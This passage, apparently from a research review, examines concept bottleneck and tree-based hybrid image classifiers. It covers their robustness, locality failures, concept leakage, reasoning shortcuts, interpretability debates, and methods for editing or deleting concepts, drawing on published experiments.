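The plain linear layer was the most accurate in every column. On ImageNet, the damage lowered its accuracy by 23 points and that of the bottlenecks by 22 to 25, so the concepts made little difference to the drop. On the birds, the linear layer's accuracy fell by 22 points and that of the bottlenecks by 27 to 41.

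Zhang and colleagues traced much of the damage to the concept scores. At the highest severity, the features still pointed in a broadly similar direction to those of the clean image, but the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet pictures and 89% to 100% of bird pictures, depending on the model. A short tree that tested the highest-scoring concept first would often have taken the wrong branch.

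The problem was worst in DCBM, which divides each score by its normal spread before the decision. Its scores are tiny and close together, so this step magnifies small changes. In one picture of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The normal spread was 0.00003, so after the division the score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its answer to "American egret". The list of concepts it produced to explain the answer would not have alerted a reader to the damage.

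These results don't contradict TravelingBirds, where bottlenecks had a clear advantage, because noise and dead pixels are not spurious features and these bottlenecks use a transformer instead of a CNN. But they show that robustness to one kind of change doesn't always carry over to another. Some concepts were much steadier than others, so the researchers removed the least steady ones and retrained the linear layer on the rest. Accuracy on damaged images rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds, but all three models were still less accurate than the layer without concepts.

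## Can a part detector be right for the wrong reason?

A detector can output "handle" correctly for every mug in a test set without detecting handles. It may rely on the rest of the mug or on the desk, which researchers call a failure of locality. Its score may also be slightly higher for mugs than for jugs, which causes leakage: the decision stage can tell the two apart using a score meant to indicate only a handle. If nobody labelled the handles, the output named "handle" may represent something else that happens to satisfy the rules, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Label accuracy doesn't reveal any of these problems, and they need different remedies.

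### Inferring a part from its surroundings

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. For the concept "handle", the region is roughly the pixels that show the handle. A detector respects locality if changes outside the region do not change its output.

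In their most direct test, they blacked out a patch around one part of a bird in the CUB images and measured how far the scores for that part's concepts moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the right part moved the scores by 0.113 on average, and hiding an unrelated part moved them by 0.107. A mask can disturb a network whatever it covers, so the important result is the tiny difference between the two. With the tail covered, the model still reported the tail's colour, apparently by inferring it from the head and body. The gap was wider on everyday scenes, where the concepts were whole objects such as bowls and spoons. There, hiding the right object moved the scores by 0.144, and hiding an unrelated one moved them by 0.095.

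Birds make this kind of inference easy because their parts go together. Raman and colleagues prove a result about how well a detector can do without its own region. Suppose there are s clues elsewhere in the picture. Each turns up in at least a share β of pictures, and when it does, it gives the right answer about the concept with probability at least 1 − α. Then some detector that uses only the clues has an error of at most:

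α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that each appear in 30% of pictures and are right 95% of the time, this comes to 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A "tail colour" detector could be 92% accurate without using a single pixel of the tail. (The second term treats the clues as turning up independently, which birds' parts don't quite do.)

Raman and colleagues also tried pictures without such clues. Each position held a triangle or a square, and the shape in one position gave no information about the others. All their detectors got every concept right. The researchers then searched for the change to the rest of the picture that would move a concept's score the most. The score moved by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Depth explained the size of this movement better than the number of parameters did.

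This test is harsh because the search could fill the rest of the picture with patterns that no camera would record. Under plain masks, the same seven-layer network's score depended mainly on the shape itself. Hiding that shape moved the score by 0.50, while hiding another shape moved it by 0.05. So an attacker can exploit the rest of the picture even when using it doesn't help the network during training, but the problem with the birds under plain masks probably comes mostly from the data.

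Better data helped more than changes to the training procedure. When the training set contained more of the possible combinations of concepts, a concept's score varied less between images that had the same correct answer. Early stopping, penalising large weights and training on adversarial images all failed to bring the result of the adversarial search below about 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

### When every bird of a species gets the same labels

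The usual labels for the CUB birds are the same for every photograph of a species, which practically requires a detector to use evidence from outside the part itself. It is like labelling every mug "handle", including mugs whose handle points away from the camera. A detector that reported only visible handles would be scored as wrong on those pictures, so training pushes it to recognise the mug first and infer the handle from that.

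Saralajew and colleagues compared the usual species-level labels with the annotators' original notes on each photograph. The two matched for about 82% of the pairs of image and attribute, and for 84% when the annotator was certain. A detector that agreed perfectly with the notes would therefore score about 82% against the species-level labels, but concept models routinely score about 95%. Some of the disagreement is annotators' error, so a perfect observer might score somewhat higher than 82%. Still, the attribute error of about 3% that Koh and colleagues reported is less reassuring in light of this comparison, because a detector can hardly reach so low an error without identifying the species.

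To find out where the information comes from, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets, which are CNNs in which each feature depends on only one small square of the image. They trained a network on the attributes alone, froze it, and then fitted a linear classifier to identify the species from its attribute scores.

| Network | Area behind each feature | Attribute accuracy | Species accuracy from the attribute scores |
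|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting features to 33 × 33 pixels lowered species accuracy by 29 points. The scores were then about as informative as the annotators' notes, from which a classifier had identified 37.5% of the birds. The comparison is imperfect because a BagNet also differs from a ResNet in other ways, and the smallest patches can't contain a whole wing pattern or the shape of a beak.

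Even the BagNet-33 detectors often used the wrong part. Each of their scores comes from one patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch lay near the part the concept describes. With species-level labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all 112 labels, so the detectors used the head for wing and tail concepts as well. When the researchers trained the same network on the notes for each photograph, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies. The figures for tails and legs remained low, at 8% and 4%.

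In the BagNet trained on species-level labels, blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring another part lowered the scores of that part's concepts by only 0.135.

The same test gave a more worrying result on a concept embedding model, a popular variant of the concept bottleneck that represents each concept by a list of numbers as well as a score. Blurring a part lowered its concepts' scores by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than blurring a random patch. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so someone using the scores to understand the model would have seen almost no sign of the change.

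How much this matters depends on what the hybrid is for. A detector that infers a bird's tail from its head may still work well against a new background, because the head is part of the bird. But the network is then doing classification that the tree was meant to do. If the network identifies the species and then fills in the matching attributes, the tree only translates them back into a name. For the mug with a broken handle, a true handle detector reports no handle, so the kitchen tree wrongly returns "bowl". If the detector instead infers handles from mug-shaped bodies, it reports a handle and the tree returns "mug", but only because the CNN had already recognised the mug.

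### Classifying the pieces separately

One remedy is to cut the picture into pieces before running any concept detector. Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) do this with three ready-made networks in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*. CLIP, which matches images to text, picks the concepts that seem relevant to the picture. A second network draws a box around each of them, and a third cuts out the object inside the box. The classifier then processes each piece separately, so the score for "wing" in one piece can't depend on the pixels of another.

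For each piece i and class y, the model calculates a class score g from the piece's concepts and a weight α that determines how much the piece counts. The total for the class is:

score(y) = Σᵢ α(i, y) × g(i, y)

The terms of this sum also serve as the explanation. If a wing contributed 2.1 to "landbird" and a foot contributed 0.3, those are the numbers the classifier added, rather than a later estimate of what mattered. The weights in each class add up to 1.

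On Waterbirds, the system's worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best other concept model tested. It reached 87.4% on a similar set of computer-generated dog images, in which companion dogs usually stood on snow and working dogs in jungle. Its training used no background labels. Still, 72.0% is modest. Kirichenko and colleagues' ordinary network did slightly better even before they refitted its last layer, and Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that methods without concepts can do better on the worst group.

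A part detector can be right for the wrong reason, probably in part because knowing where the evidence came from doesn't make it the right evidence. If the list of concepts includes one such as "water", a patch of lake becomes one of the pieces and the classifier can give it a large weight, although a person can at least see that it did. A detector that receives only the wing can also learn to recognise the species from it and report other features typical of that species, if its labels reward that.

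### Leakage through soft scores

Leakage can occur even in a detector that uses exactly the right pixels. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define it as the information about the label that soft concepts carry and hard ones do not:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the label, c the hard concepts (yes-or-no answers), ĉ the soft scores and H the entropy in bits. The formula gives how much the soft scores reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the yes-or-no answers.

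Suppose 50 mugs and 50 jugs all have "handle = 1" and match on every other concept in the list. The hard concepts can't separate them, so the entropy of the class label is 1 bit. Now suppose the handle score is above 0.9 for 45 of the mugs but only 5 of the jugs. Splitting at 0.9 gives two groups that are each 90% one class, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. The score has therefore leaked about 0.53 bits, and a tree that splits on it improves from 50% to 90% accuracy. Its rule would be "mug if the handle score is above 0.9", even though having a handle doesn't distinguish mugs from jugs here.

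One might hope to find leakage by growing one tree on hard concepts and another on soft ones, then comparing them. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that this doesn't work well. A different threshold at the root sends different images down each branch, and after that the two trees have little in common. Their own method grows the soft tree out of the hard one:

1. Train the concept detector, and separately grow a decision tree on the correct yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of training images per leaf.
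2. Adjust the detector's scores so that a score of 0.7 is right about 70% of the time.
3. At each leaf, collect the training images that arrive there. Replace the hard values of the concepts tested on the way with the detector's scores, and leave the other concepts hard.
4. Try to grow a further tree from that leaf, with the same minimum number of images.

The hard tree had already stopped at this leaf, and the minimum size hasn't changed, so any new split must come from the scores. The drop in entropy at the split is the number of bits leaked. An engineer can then see which decisions depend on leakage and remove the added branches where they aren't wanted.

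The method was tested on handwritten digits, with concepts such as the length, thickness and slant of the strokes, and on the CUB birds, with only 45 of the 112 attributes to imitate an incomplete list. The table gives the share of images that each tree classified correctly.

| What the tree receives | Digits | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts only | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Hard concepts, then soft scores at the leaves | 49.6% | 47.4% |
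| Soft scores throughout | 48.4% | 55.6% |
| Hard concepts, then scores from a jointly trained detector | 83.2% | 56.6% |

The last row shows how much information about the label joint training can hide in the concept scores. Length, thickness and slant don't distinguish ten digits very well, but training their scores jointly with the label raised the tree's accuracy on the digits by 36 points. The detector's accuracy on the concepts fell only from 89.9% to 83.4%. A neural decision stage on the same scores reached 98.2% on the digits. These figures come from training with little weight on the concepts. When Ragkousis and Parbhoo made that weight a thousand times larger, the tree's accuracy on the digits dropped to 50.7%, so most of the leakage had gone.

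In a smaller version with only the digits 6, 8 and 9, the hard tree had 15 paths. Scores from the separately trained detector extended three of these paths. The path with the largest leak gained 0.23 bits from the score for "large length", which raised accuracy on that path from 45% to 58%. With the jointly trained detector, six paths had leaks, and the leak on this same path was 0.97 bits.

The method probably finds only part of the leakage. On the bird images, soft scores throughout the tree gained 9 points over hard concepts, while soft scores at the leaves gained less than one. The rest of the gain may come from concepts that aren't on the path to a leaf, or from weak signals spread over many concepts.

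Some leaks make sense to a person. The hard tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, so the method added a test of whether the detector was at least 70% sure of a solid breast pattern. Red-headed woodpeckers have a plain white breast, while red-bellied ones often show a little orange, and the detector's score reflects this difference better than a yes or no. Other leaks make no sense, such as a rule added in a test on intensive-care records that raised the predicted chance of survival when the detector was over 90% sure that a patient's kidneys were in a severe condition.

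This is why not everyone wants to eliminate leakage. Saralajew and colleagues cite an argument by Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) that a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need some leakage to be accurate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo found that leakage shrank as they added concepts. For the mugs and jugs, adding "spout" to the list is the better remedy.

### Random words and hard answers

A concept bottleneck model can be about as accurate when its concepts are replaced with random words. Yan and colleagues showed this in 2023, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026). Models with real concepts score far above chance on the usual benchmarks, so models with random words must do so too.

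Many recent concept bottlenecks don't require concept labels because they score an image by how well its CLIP features match each word. Each score is roughly a weighted sum of the same features. A few hundred different sums preserve most of the information in the features, whichever words produced the weights, and a linear layer can then combine them to predict the class. High accuracy is therefore not evidence that the classifier uses the concepts' meanings.

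De Santis and colleagues limit this by capping how many concepts may contribute to a decision, since a few arbitrary sums can't carry much information. They also warn about automatic labelling that depends on the class. If software searches for handles only in photographs labelled "mug", the handle label hints at the class, and so will the output of a detector trained on it. In their method, they have a chatbot that accepts images label up to about 1,000 pictures per concept, drawn from across the classes.

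Replacing scores with yes-or-no answers does little to solve the problem on the CUB birds. Saralajew and colleagues fitted one classifier to a bottleneck's soft scores and another to the same scores rounded to yes or no. With the usual species-level labels, accuracy was 69.0% with soft scores and 68.5% with rounded ones. A pattern of 112 yes-or-no answers is more than enough to identify one of 200 species, so the rounded answers can still encode the species if the detector has recognised it. With labels for each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy more, from 57.2% to 52.1%. Hard concepts block leakage as Ragkousis and Parbhoo define it, but they don't prevent a detector from inferring the tail from the head.

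Concept embedding models can also use information that the scores don't contain, because their decision stage receives both the scores and the lists of numbers behind them. The model that Saralajew and colleagues tested identified 76.9% of the birds, while a classifier that used only that model's scores identified 69.7%.

### Detectors that swap meanings

Labelling concepts is expensive, so some hybrids train their detectors only on the final labels and rely on the rules to give the concepts their meaning. Suppose the only rule is "mug if handle and open top", and two detectors learn from photographs labelled "mug" or "not mug". If the "handle" detector learns to detect open tops and the "open top" detector learns to detect handles, the classifier gives the same answers as it would if each detector matched its name.

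The swap is one of 27 ways the two detectors can get every label right. Both must respond to an object that has both parts, or the rule won't return "mug". For an object with only a handle, the rule returns "not mug" whether the handle detector responds alone, the open-top detector responds alone, or neither responds. The same three options exist for an object with only an open top and for one with neither part, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Only one of them has each detector responding to the part it is named after. In another, both detectors respond only to whole mugs.

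Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the general formula behind this count. Let g be the true combination of parts, β the rules and α a way of turning true parts into reported ones. The number of solutions is the number of different α for which:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

All but one of the solutions are reasoning shortcuts. More training photographs of the same kind can't remove them, because every solution already fits perfectly. The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, which combinations appear in the data, what else training rewards, and what the detectors can compute.

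Adding the rule "bowl if open top and no handle" reduces the 27 solutions to 4, and also adding "suitcase if handle and no open top" reduces them to 1, because every combination of parts then has its own label. The mug rule alone is enough if one detector receives only the part of the image where a handle would be and the other receives only the top of the object. But the photographs must then include objects with just a handle and objects with just an open top, as well as mugs. Without objects that have a handle and a closed top, such as suitcases, the "open top" detector can output yes for every image without causing a mistake.

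Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. Its detectors can confuse the two without ever causing a wrong decision. If an engineer then reuses the detectors in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights, the ambulance may fail to stop for pedestrians.

The researchers trained three kinds of rule-based system to add two handwritten digits, using pictures of every possible pair but no labels for the individual digits. Of the models that learned the task well, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut. None had when the network was made to process each digit separately, though this was easy to do because the digits already came as separate pictures.

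Separate processing wasn't enough when the data had gaps. In another experiment, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, and even digits never appeared with odd ones. On F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, the systems got 85 to 99 for the sums but at most 0.3 for the digits. They usually got the sum right while misidentifying nearly every digit.

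They then tried three remedies: labels for some of the digits, a penalty when the system could not redraw the picture from its concepts, and a reward for using all the concepts evenly. No single remedy worked for all three systems. Combining the remedies raised the digit score to 96 and 98.5 in two systems but only to 47 in the third. In a separate test, having the systems learn to multiply as well as add worked better, with digit scores of 98 to nearly 100 in all three.

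Real driving scenes were harder. One system used 21 concepts to choose between actions such as stopping and turning left. Adding concept labels raised its concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2, so part of the original action score had depended on concepts that didn't match their intended meanings.

### When the rules are learned too

A decision tree fitted to detector outputs learns its rules from data, which allows even more shortcuts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues counted the shortcuts for a task in which a model sees two digits from 0 to 4 and decides whether their sum is odd or even. There are 64 when the rule is fixed and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule.

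They also prove when a model can't go wrong. Its concepts and rules must be the intended ones, apart from the order and naming of the outputs, if it fits the data perfectly and four conditions hold:

1. Every image contains enough to determine its concepts.
2. The concepts always determine the label.
3. When two combinations of concepts lead to different labels, the decision stage is never more confident about a mixture of them than about the clearer of the two.
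4. No unintended pairing of definite concept meanings with definite rules gives the right label for every combination in the training data.

Photographs of everyday objects easily violate these conditions. A mug with its handle turned away violates the first, and mugs and jugs that match on every listed concept violate the second. The fourth is the hardest to satisfy because it rules out all those thousands of alternatives.

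One experiment trained a concept bottleneck to tell whether the sum of two digits was odd or even. The training pairs were two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The test pairs were an even digit followed by an odd one. Some versions were given labels for the digits, and some had their decision stage trained directly on the rule, using correct digits paired with the correct answer. The table gives F1 scores for the final answer, where 1 is perfect.

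| Digit labels | Training on the rule | Familiar kinds of pair | Even digit first, then odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without digit labels, the model was almost perfect on familiar pairs and almost always wrong on new ones. It could reduce each digit to "odd" or "even" and learn a simple rule that fit the three kinds of pair it had seen. Labels for the digits alone weren't enough, because the decision stage could still learn the wrong rule from correct digits. Similarly, in a hybrid with a learned tree, good part labels don't guarantee good rules if the training objects leave out the combinations needed to tell the right rule from a wrong one.

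Redrawing the picture and using the concepts evenly had helped in some combinations when the rules were fixed, but they brought no benefit here. A third technique, which trains the network to treat altered copies of an image alike, stopped different digits from merging into one concept but didn't give the concepts the right meanings.

A designer with explicit rules can at least check them before training anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) uses a logic solver to find every way of assigning meanings to the outputs that satisfies the rules. Suppose four outputs each stand for a different digit from 0 to 3, and the only rules are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. When the solver finds more than one assignment, the method adds facts,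 such as the meaning of a particular output, until only the intended assignment is left.

A set of rules can allow a shortcut even when no two concepts can trade places. Takemura and colleagues prove that a safe set must rule out such swaps, but they also construct rules that do so and still let several concepts exchange meanings in a circle. Confirming that rules are safe therefore requires a full search, which can become impractical for large sets because the problem is coNP-complete (no known method solves every large case quickly).

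### Swapping the detectors between models

If "handle" means the same thing in two models, one model's detectors should work with the other's decision stage. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five bottleneck models from different random starting points, training each model's detectors and decision stage together, and then paired each model's detectors with every other model's decision stage.

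Each synthetic picture showed one coloured shape, described by ten concepts for its shape, colour, size and position. The task had five classes, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time. The researchers varied how much weight training gave to the concept labels.

| Weight on concept labels | Original pairs | Swapped pairs | Concepts detected correctly | Swapped pairs, with the remedy |
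|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 27.1% |

With the lowest weight, the original models were still almost perfect, but their concept detectors were right only about as often as a coin flip. In effect, each model's detectors had learned a code that only its own decision stage could use. The concept names and the 99.6% accuracy would not have revealed this.

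The remedy in the last column trains one set of detectors with five decision stages and hides a random fifth of the concepts from each stage. This reduces the training benefit of a code that suits only one decision stage. The remedy nearly doubled the accuracy of swapped pairs at the middle weight but did little at the lowest. A further penalty for relying on badly detected concepts added about two points at both weights. Giving the concept labels full weight had a much larger effect than any of these changes.

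On the CUB birds, with full weight on the labels, swapping made almost no difference, with original pairs identifying 70.7% of the birds and swapped pairs 70.2%. The five detectors sometimes gave conflicting scores for the same picture. For one groove-billed ani, an all-black bird, their scores for "grey legs" were 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model wrongly returned "shiny cowbird". Pictures with conflicting scores were more likely to be misclassified, so a hybrid could send them to a person.

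However, the test can't reveal a mistake that all the detectors share. Five detectors that all infer tail colour from the head would still be interchangeable. These bottlenecks could share that mistake because they learned from the usual species-level labels, the same kind that led Saralajew and colleagues' detectors to use the head as a substitute for the wings and tail.

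## Can people read the rules and remove a spurious one?

A handle detector can respond to desks without anyone noticing. A person reading the tree could find the test that depends on desks and remove it, provided that the names in the rules are right and the classifier still works after the edit.

### Is a tree easier to check than a network?

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) argues for readable models. *Reflections on Rudin's interpretability classic*, by Vijayaraghavan, summarises her distinction between building an interpretable model and explaining, after the fact, a "black box" that people can't understand directly. An interpretable model obeys constraints suited to its task from the start, for example by splitting into sub-models. Rudin wants such models to have priority wherever the stakes are high. This favours trees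 that make the decisions over trees that only describe a network still in use.

Others doubt that the advice works for photographs. Daniel Filan, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), hoped in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* that developers could train networks to be transparent with little loss of performance. Filan cited one paper's argument that many different models perform about equally well on a task, so some of them should be readable. Filan also cited a paper on training models so that small decision trees could represent them.

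A commenter under the post compared the first argument to saying that some NBA players must be short because there are many of them. The commenter also thought the small trees worked only on simple tasks. On the task that looked hardest, picking out certain speech sounds in audio, a neural network scored about 0.95 and a tree about 0.75, where guessing scores 0.5. The commenter cited Rudin's argument that models can be both interpretable and accurate, and agreed with it for the simple tasks with few inputs that such work tends to study, but didn't think it applied to image classifiers.

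Hybrids partly avoid this objection because the CNN turns the photograph into a table row, and trees do well on tables. The accuracy of Wan and colleagues' tree stayed within a point of the original network's on ImageNet. But a person can read only the part of the system that was simple enough for a tree, and the CNN takes much longer to understand. The same commenter noted that Chris Olah's team had spent several years on one image classifier and was perhaps getting close to understanding how it works.

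John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes that logic and probability models are more interpretable than deep networks in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Wentworth's example is a small diagram of causes. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram looks clear because of its labels, which the calculations don't use. If someone replaced "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the model would give the same results, but a reader would have no idea what it was about. Wentworth thinks interpreting a model means matching the quantities inside it to things in the world. Naming a node "tree" doesn't do this, and checking that the node responds to trees is as hard as checking a neuron. Wentworth suggests that unlabelled networks may even be preferable,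 because nobody looks at one and imagines that they understand it.

In experiments on hybrids, concepts and parts had sensible names that did not reliably describe what the model detected. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's least supervised models almost always classified images correctly, although their named concepts were hardly better than guesses. Saralajew and colleagues' detectors for wings and tails often relied on the head. Still, a named feature is easier to check than an unnamed one, because people don't first have to guess what to test. They can compare a "handle" output with photographs labelled for handles, or cover the handle and see whether the output changes.

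Several commenters objected to Wentworth's title. One argued that if one kind of model needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem and another needs 5,000, the first is easier to understand, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's tree had far fewer weights than the layers it replaced, but the convolutional layers below it were as hard to read as before.

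Another commenter argued that the important difference is whether a model is learned. Older systems look clearer because a person chose the meaning of each part in advance, and a neural network designed the same way would be clear too. On this view, a hand-written kitchen tree is clearer than a network, but a tree fitted to data may not be.

A third reply argued that knowing a model's structure is useful even when its parts have no names. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out a known method of reasoning over a large diagram of causes, they would count that as great progress, even if they couldn't name the items in the diagram. People who build the diagram directly know this from the start. An ordinary decision tree offers something similar, because anyone can see which tests affected a particular answer and which didn't.

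Someone who works on probabilistic programming (writing models as programs that involve chance) gave the reply most relevant to mugs and saucepans. They thought readable structure might lower performance on low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not on how parts combine into "furniture-like objects". The hybrid divides the work the same way, with the CNN finding a seat and legs and the rules deciding that they make a chair. The commenter cited no experiment. In the PartImageNet++ tests, deciding from parts didn't lower ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, though the final classifier was a neural network.

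Another participant in the discussion attributed a pessimistic law to the writer gwern: "Any model simple enough to be interpretable is too simple to be useful." A reply gave counterexamples, including the Unity game engine and an epidemic simulator. People wrote these large symbolic models and can improve them, even if no one person understands a whole model. But neither was learned from data. In a separate exchange, *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?*, a commenter wrote that nobody knows of a design combining networks and symbols that is meaningfully safer than deep learning.

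Much of the disagreement comes from using "interpretable" for two different checks. The first is whether the answer follows from the parts the network reported, which is easy to check with a short tree. The second is whether the network reported those parts correctly and for the right reason, which is as hard to check with a tree as with a linear layer.

### What people learned from a short list of features

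A linear decision stage can also be short enough to read. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept a trained network's features and fitted a new linear layer with a penalty on its weights:

penalty = λ × [ α × Σ|w| + (1 − α)/2 × Σw² ]

As in the sparse oblique trees, penalizing the sum of absolute values of the weights removes features, and a larger λ removes more. Penalizing the sum of squares discourages very large weights. They trained a series of layers with different values of λ and picked the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best.

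On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 normally uses 2,048 features for every class. The sparse layer used 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Keeping the ordinary layer and reading only its largest weights would be misleading, though simpler. When Wong and colleagues let the ordinary layer use only its top ten features per class, its accuracy fell to 58.5%. With every feature except those ten, it still reached 55.2%, so someone reading the top ten would miss much of what the layer relied on. The sparse layer scored 69.8% with its top ten features and 10.8% without them.

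They then tested whether people could predict the model's behaviour. Each annotator saw five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, with their weights, and chose which of three photographs matched them best. The correct answer was the photograph that the model gave the highest probability for that class. Annotators chose correctly 63.0% of the time for the sparse layer and 35.6% for the ordinary one, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

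This benefit is much clearer than the one Wan and colleagues found when they asked people to spot a tree's mistakes, where participants did only slightly better than guessing. But the tasks are different, and a person may be able to predict what a model will do without being able to tell when it is wrong.

A short list of features can also expose a spurious one. For the ImageNet class "quill", the sparse layer seemed to use a feather-like texture and a glass bottle in the background. Someone still has to decide whether the bottle counts as part of the quill. Singla and Feizi's crowd workers made this kind of judgement about heatmaps.

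Wong and colleagues' most complete example comes from text. They compared a language network trained to detect toxic comments, which was known to treat mentions of religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, with a second version trained to avoid this bias. They fitted sparse layers to both and displayed the words that activated each feature. In the second version, identity words no longer counted as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words shown for features that counted against it, so the bias had reversed. The researchers found this unwanted rule by reading the decision stage, then confirmed it by adding the word "christianity" to clearly toxic comments. In their examples, the toxicity score fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, but this took it from just above 0.5 to just below, so the comments passed as harmless.

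### Correcting a concept in one picture

A person can also leave the rules alone and correct what they receive. Koh and colleagues designed concept bottlenecks partly for this purpose. Suppose the CNN mistakes a flaw in a knee x-ray for a bone spur. A radiologist changes the value of that concept, and the decision stage calculates the grade again:

ŷ = f(ĉ₁, …, cⱼ, …, ĉₖ)

Here the radiologist's value cⱼ replaces the predicted ĉⱼ, and the other predictions stay the same. Koh and colleagues simulated this by correcting some of the model's concept mistakes, and its accuracy rose well above that of a standard network.

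A bottleneck lets people change the grade by correcting a concept, which concept labels alone do not. A network that learns the concepts as a side task may be more accurate, but its grade doesn't depend on its "bone spur" output, so changing that output has no effect on the grade. If the decision stage receives both the concepts and other image features, a correction has some effect, but the other features may still carry the original mistake.

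A radiologist can also change a correct value to see how it affects the model's grade. If the grade falls when the joint space is set to normal, the narrow space contributed to the model's answer. Koh and colleagues stress that this result describes the model, not the patient's knee.

Koh and colleagues expect corrections to work only if the model's concepts match the real ones. The bird labels complicate this because they are the same for every photograph of a species. A correction taken from these labels, such as "this bird has a grey tail", means that the species usually has one, so it also gives the model a hint about the species. A birdwatcher who corrects only what the photograph shows may help the model less.

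Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, criticise such corrections for fixing single answers without changing the model's reasoning, so the same mistake comes back with the next picture. These corrections also don't help when a spurious concept is detected correctly. If a bottleneck identifies a waterbird partly because it detected a lake, and the picture does contain a lake, the person has no concept to correct, because the mistake is in the rule that connects lakes to waterbirds.

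Corrections also require a person to look at each picture. This may be worthwhile for an x-ray, or for a bird whose wing colour is easier to identify than its species. It is less useful for kitchen objects, because anyone who can see a looped handle can usually see that the object is a mug.

### Deleting the background concepts

Deleting a concept from the decision stage changes every later answer. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues tested such deletions in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) on a linear concept bottleneck model and one built from boosted trees.

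Their method makes the boosted trees readable by rewriting them as a sum of curves, one for each concept:

score(class) = constant + f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + fₖ(cₖ)

The program scores each picture against a list of concepts with CLIP, then trains boosted trees on the scores and computes the curves. It keeps the concepts whose curves vary most and retrains the trees on those alone. In these tests, that left a person with about ten graphs per class to look at. A typical curve is flat at low scores, rises or falls sharply around a threshold, and then flattens again.

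This additive model is easier to interpret than a linear layer, which can fit only a straight line to each concept and may use irrelevant concepts to make up for the poor fit. Bénard and colleagues show this with an artificial example. One concept has no effect until its score passes 0.5, after which its effect grows steadily. A straight line using this concept alone explains 80% of the variation in the result. The score of a second, irrelevant concept falls to zero as the first rises to 0.5, then stays at zero. Adding the two bends the line at the right place, so the linear model uses both and explains 94%. The additive model explains 99% and barely uses the second concept.

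They then planted irrelevant concepts in real tasks by adding noisy, altered copies of the real concepts' scores. With about ten concepts per class on Waterbirds, 86% of the concepts the linear model selected were planted, compared with 6% for the additive model. On ImageNet, the figures were 69% and 15%. Even without planted concepts, a linear model trained on tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle counted "horse's foot" and "feline" as evidence for a frog. A reader would notice these at once and probably want to delete them.

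Bénard and colleagues deleted 13 clearly irrelevant concepts from the linear model, which lowered its accuracy from 96.4% to 85.1%. The additive model had only five such concepts, and deleting them lowered its accuracy from 96.2% to 95.1%. The linear model lost more accuracy partly because it had more of these concepts to delete, but it evidently also depended on them.

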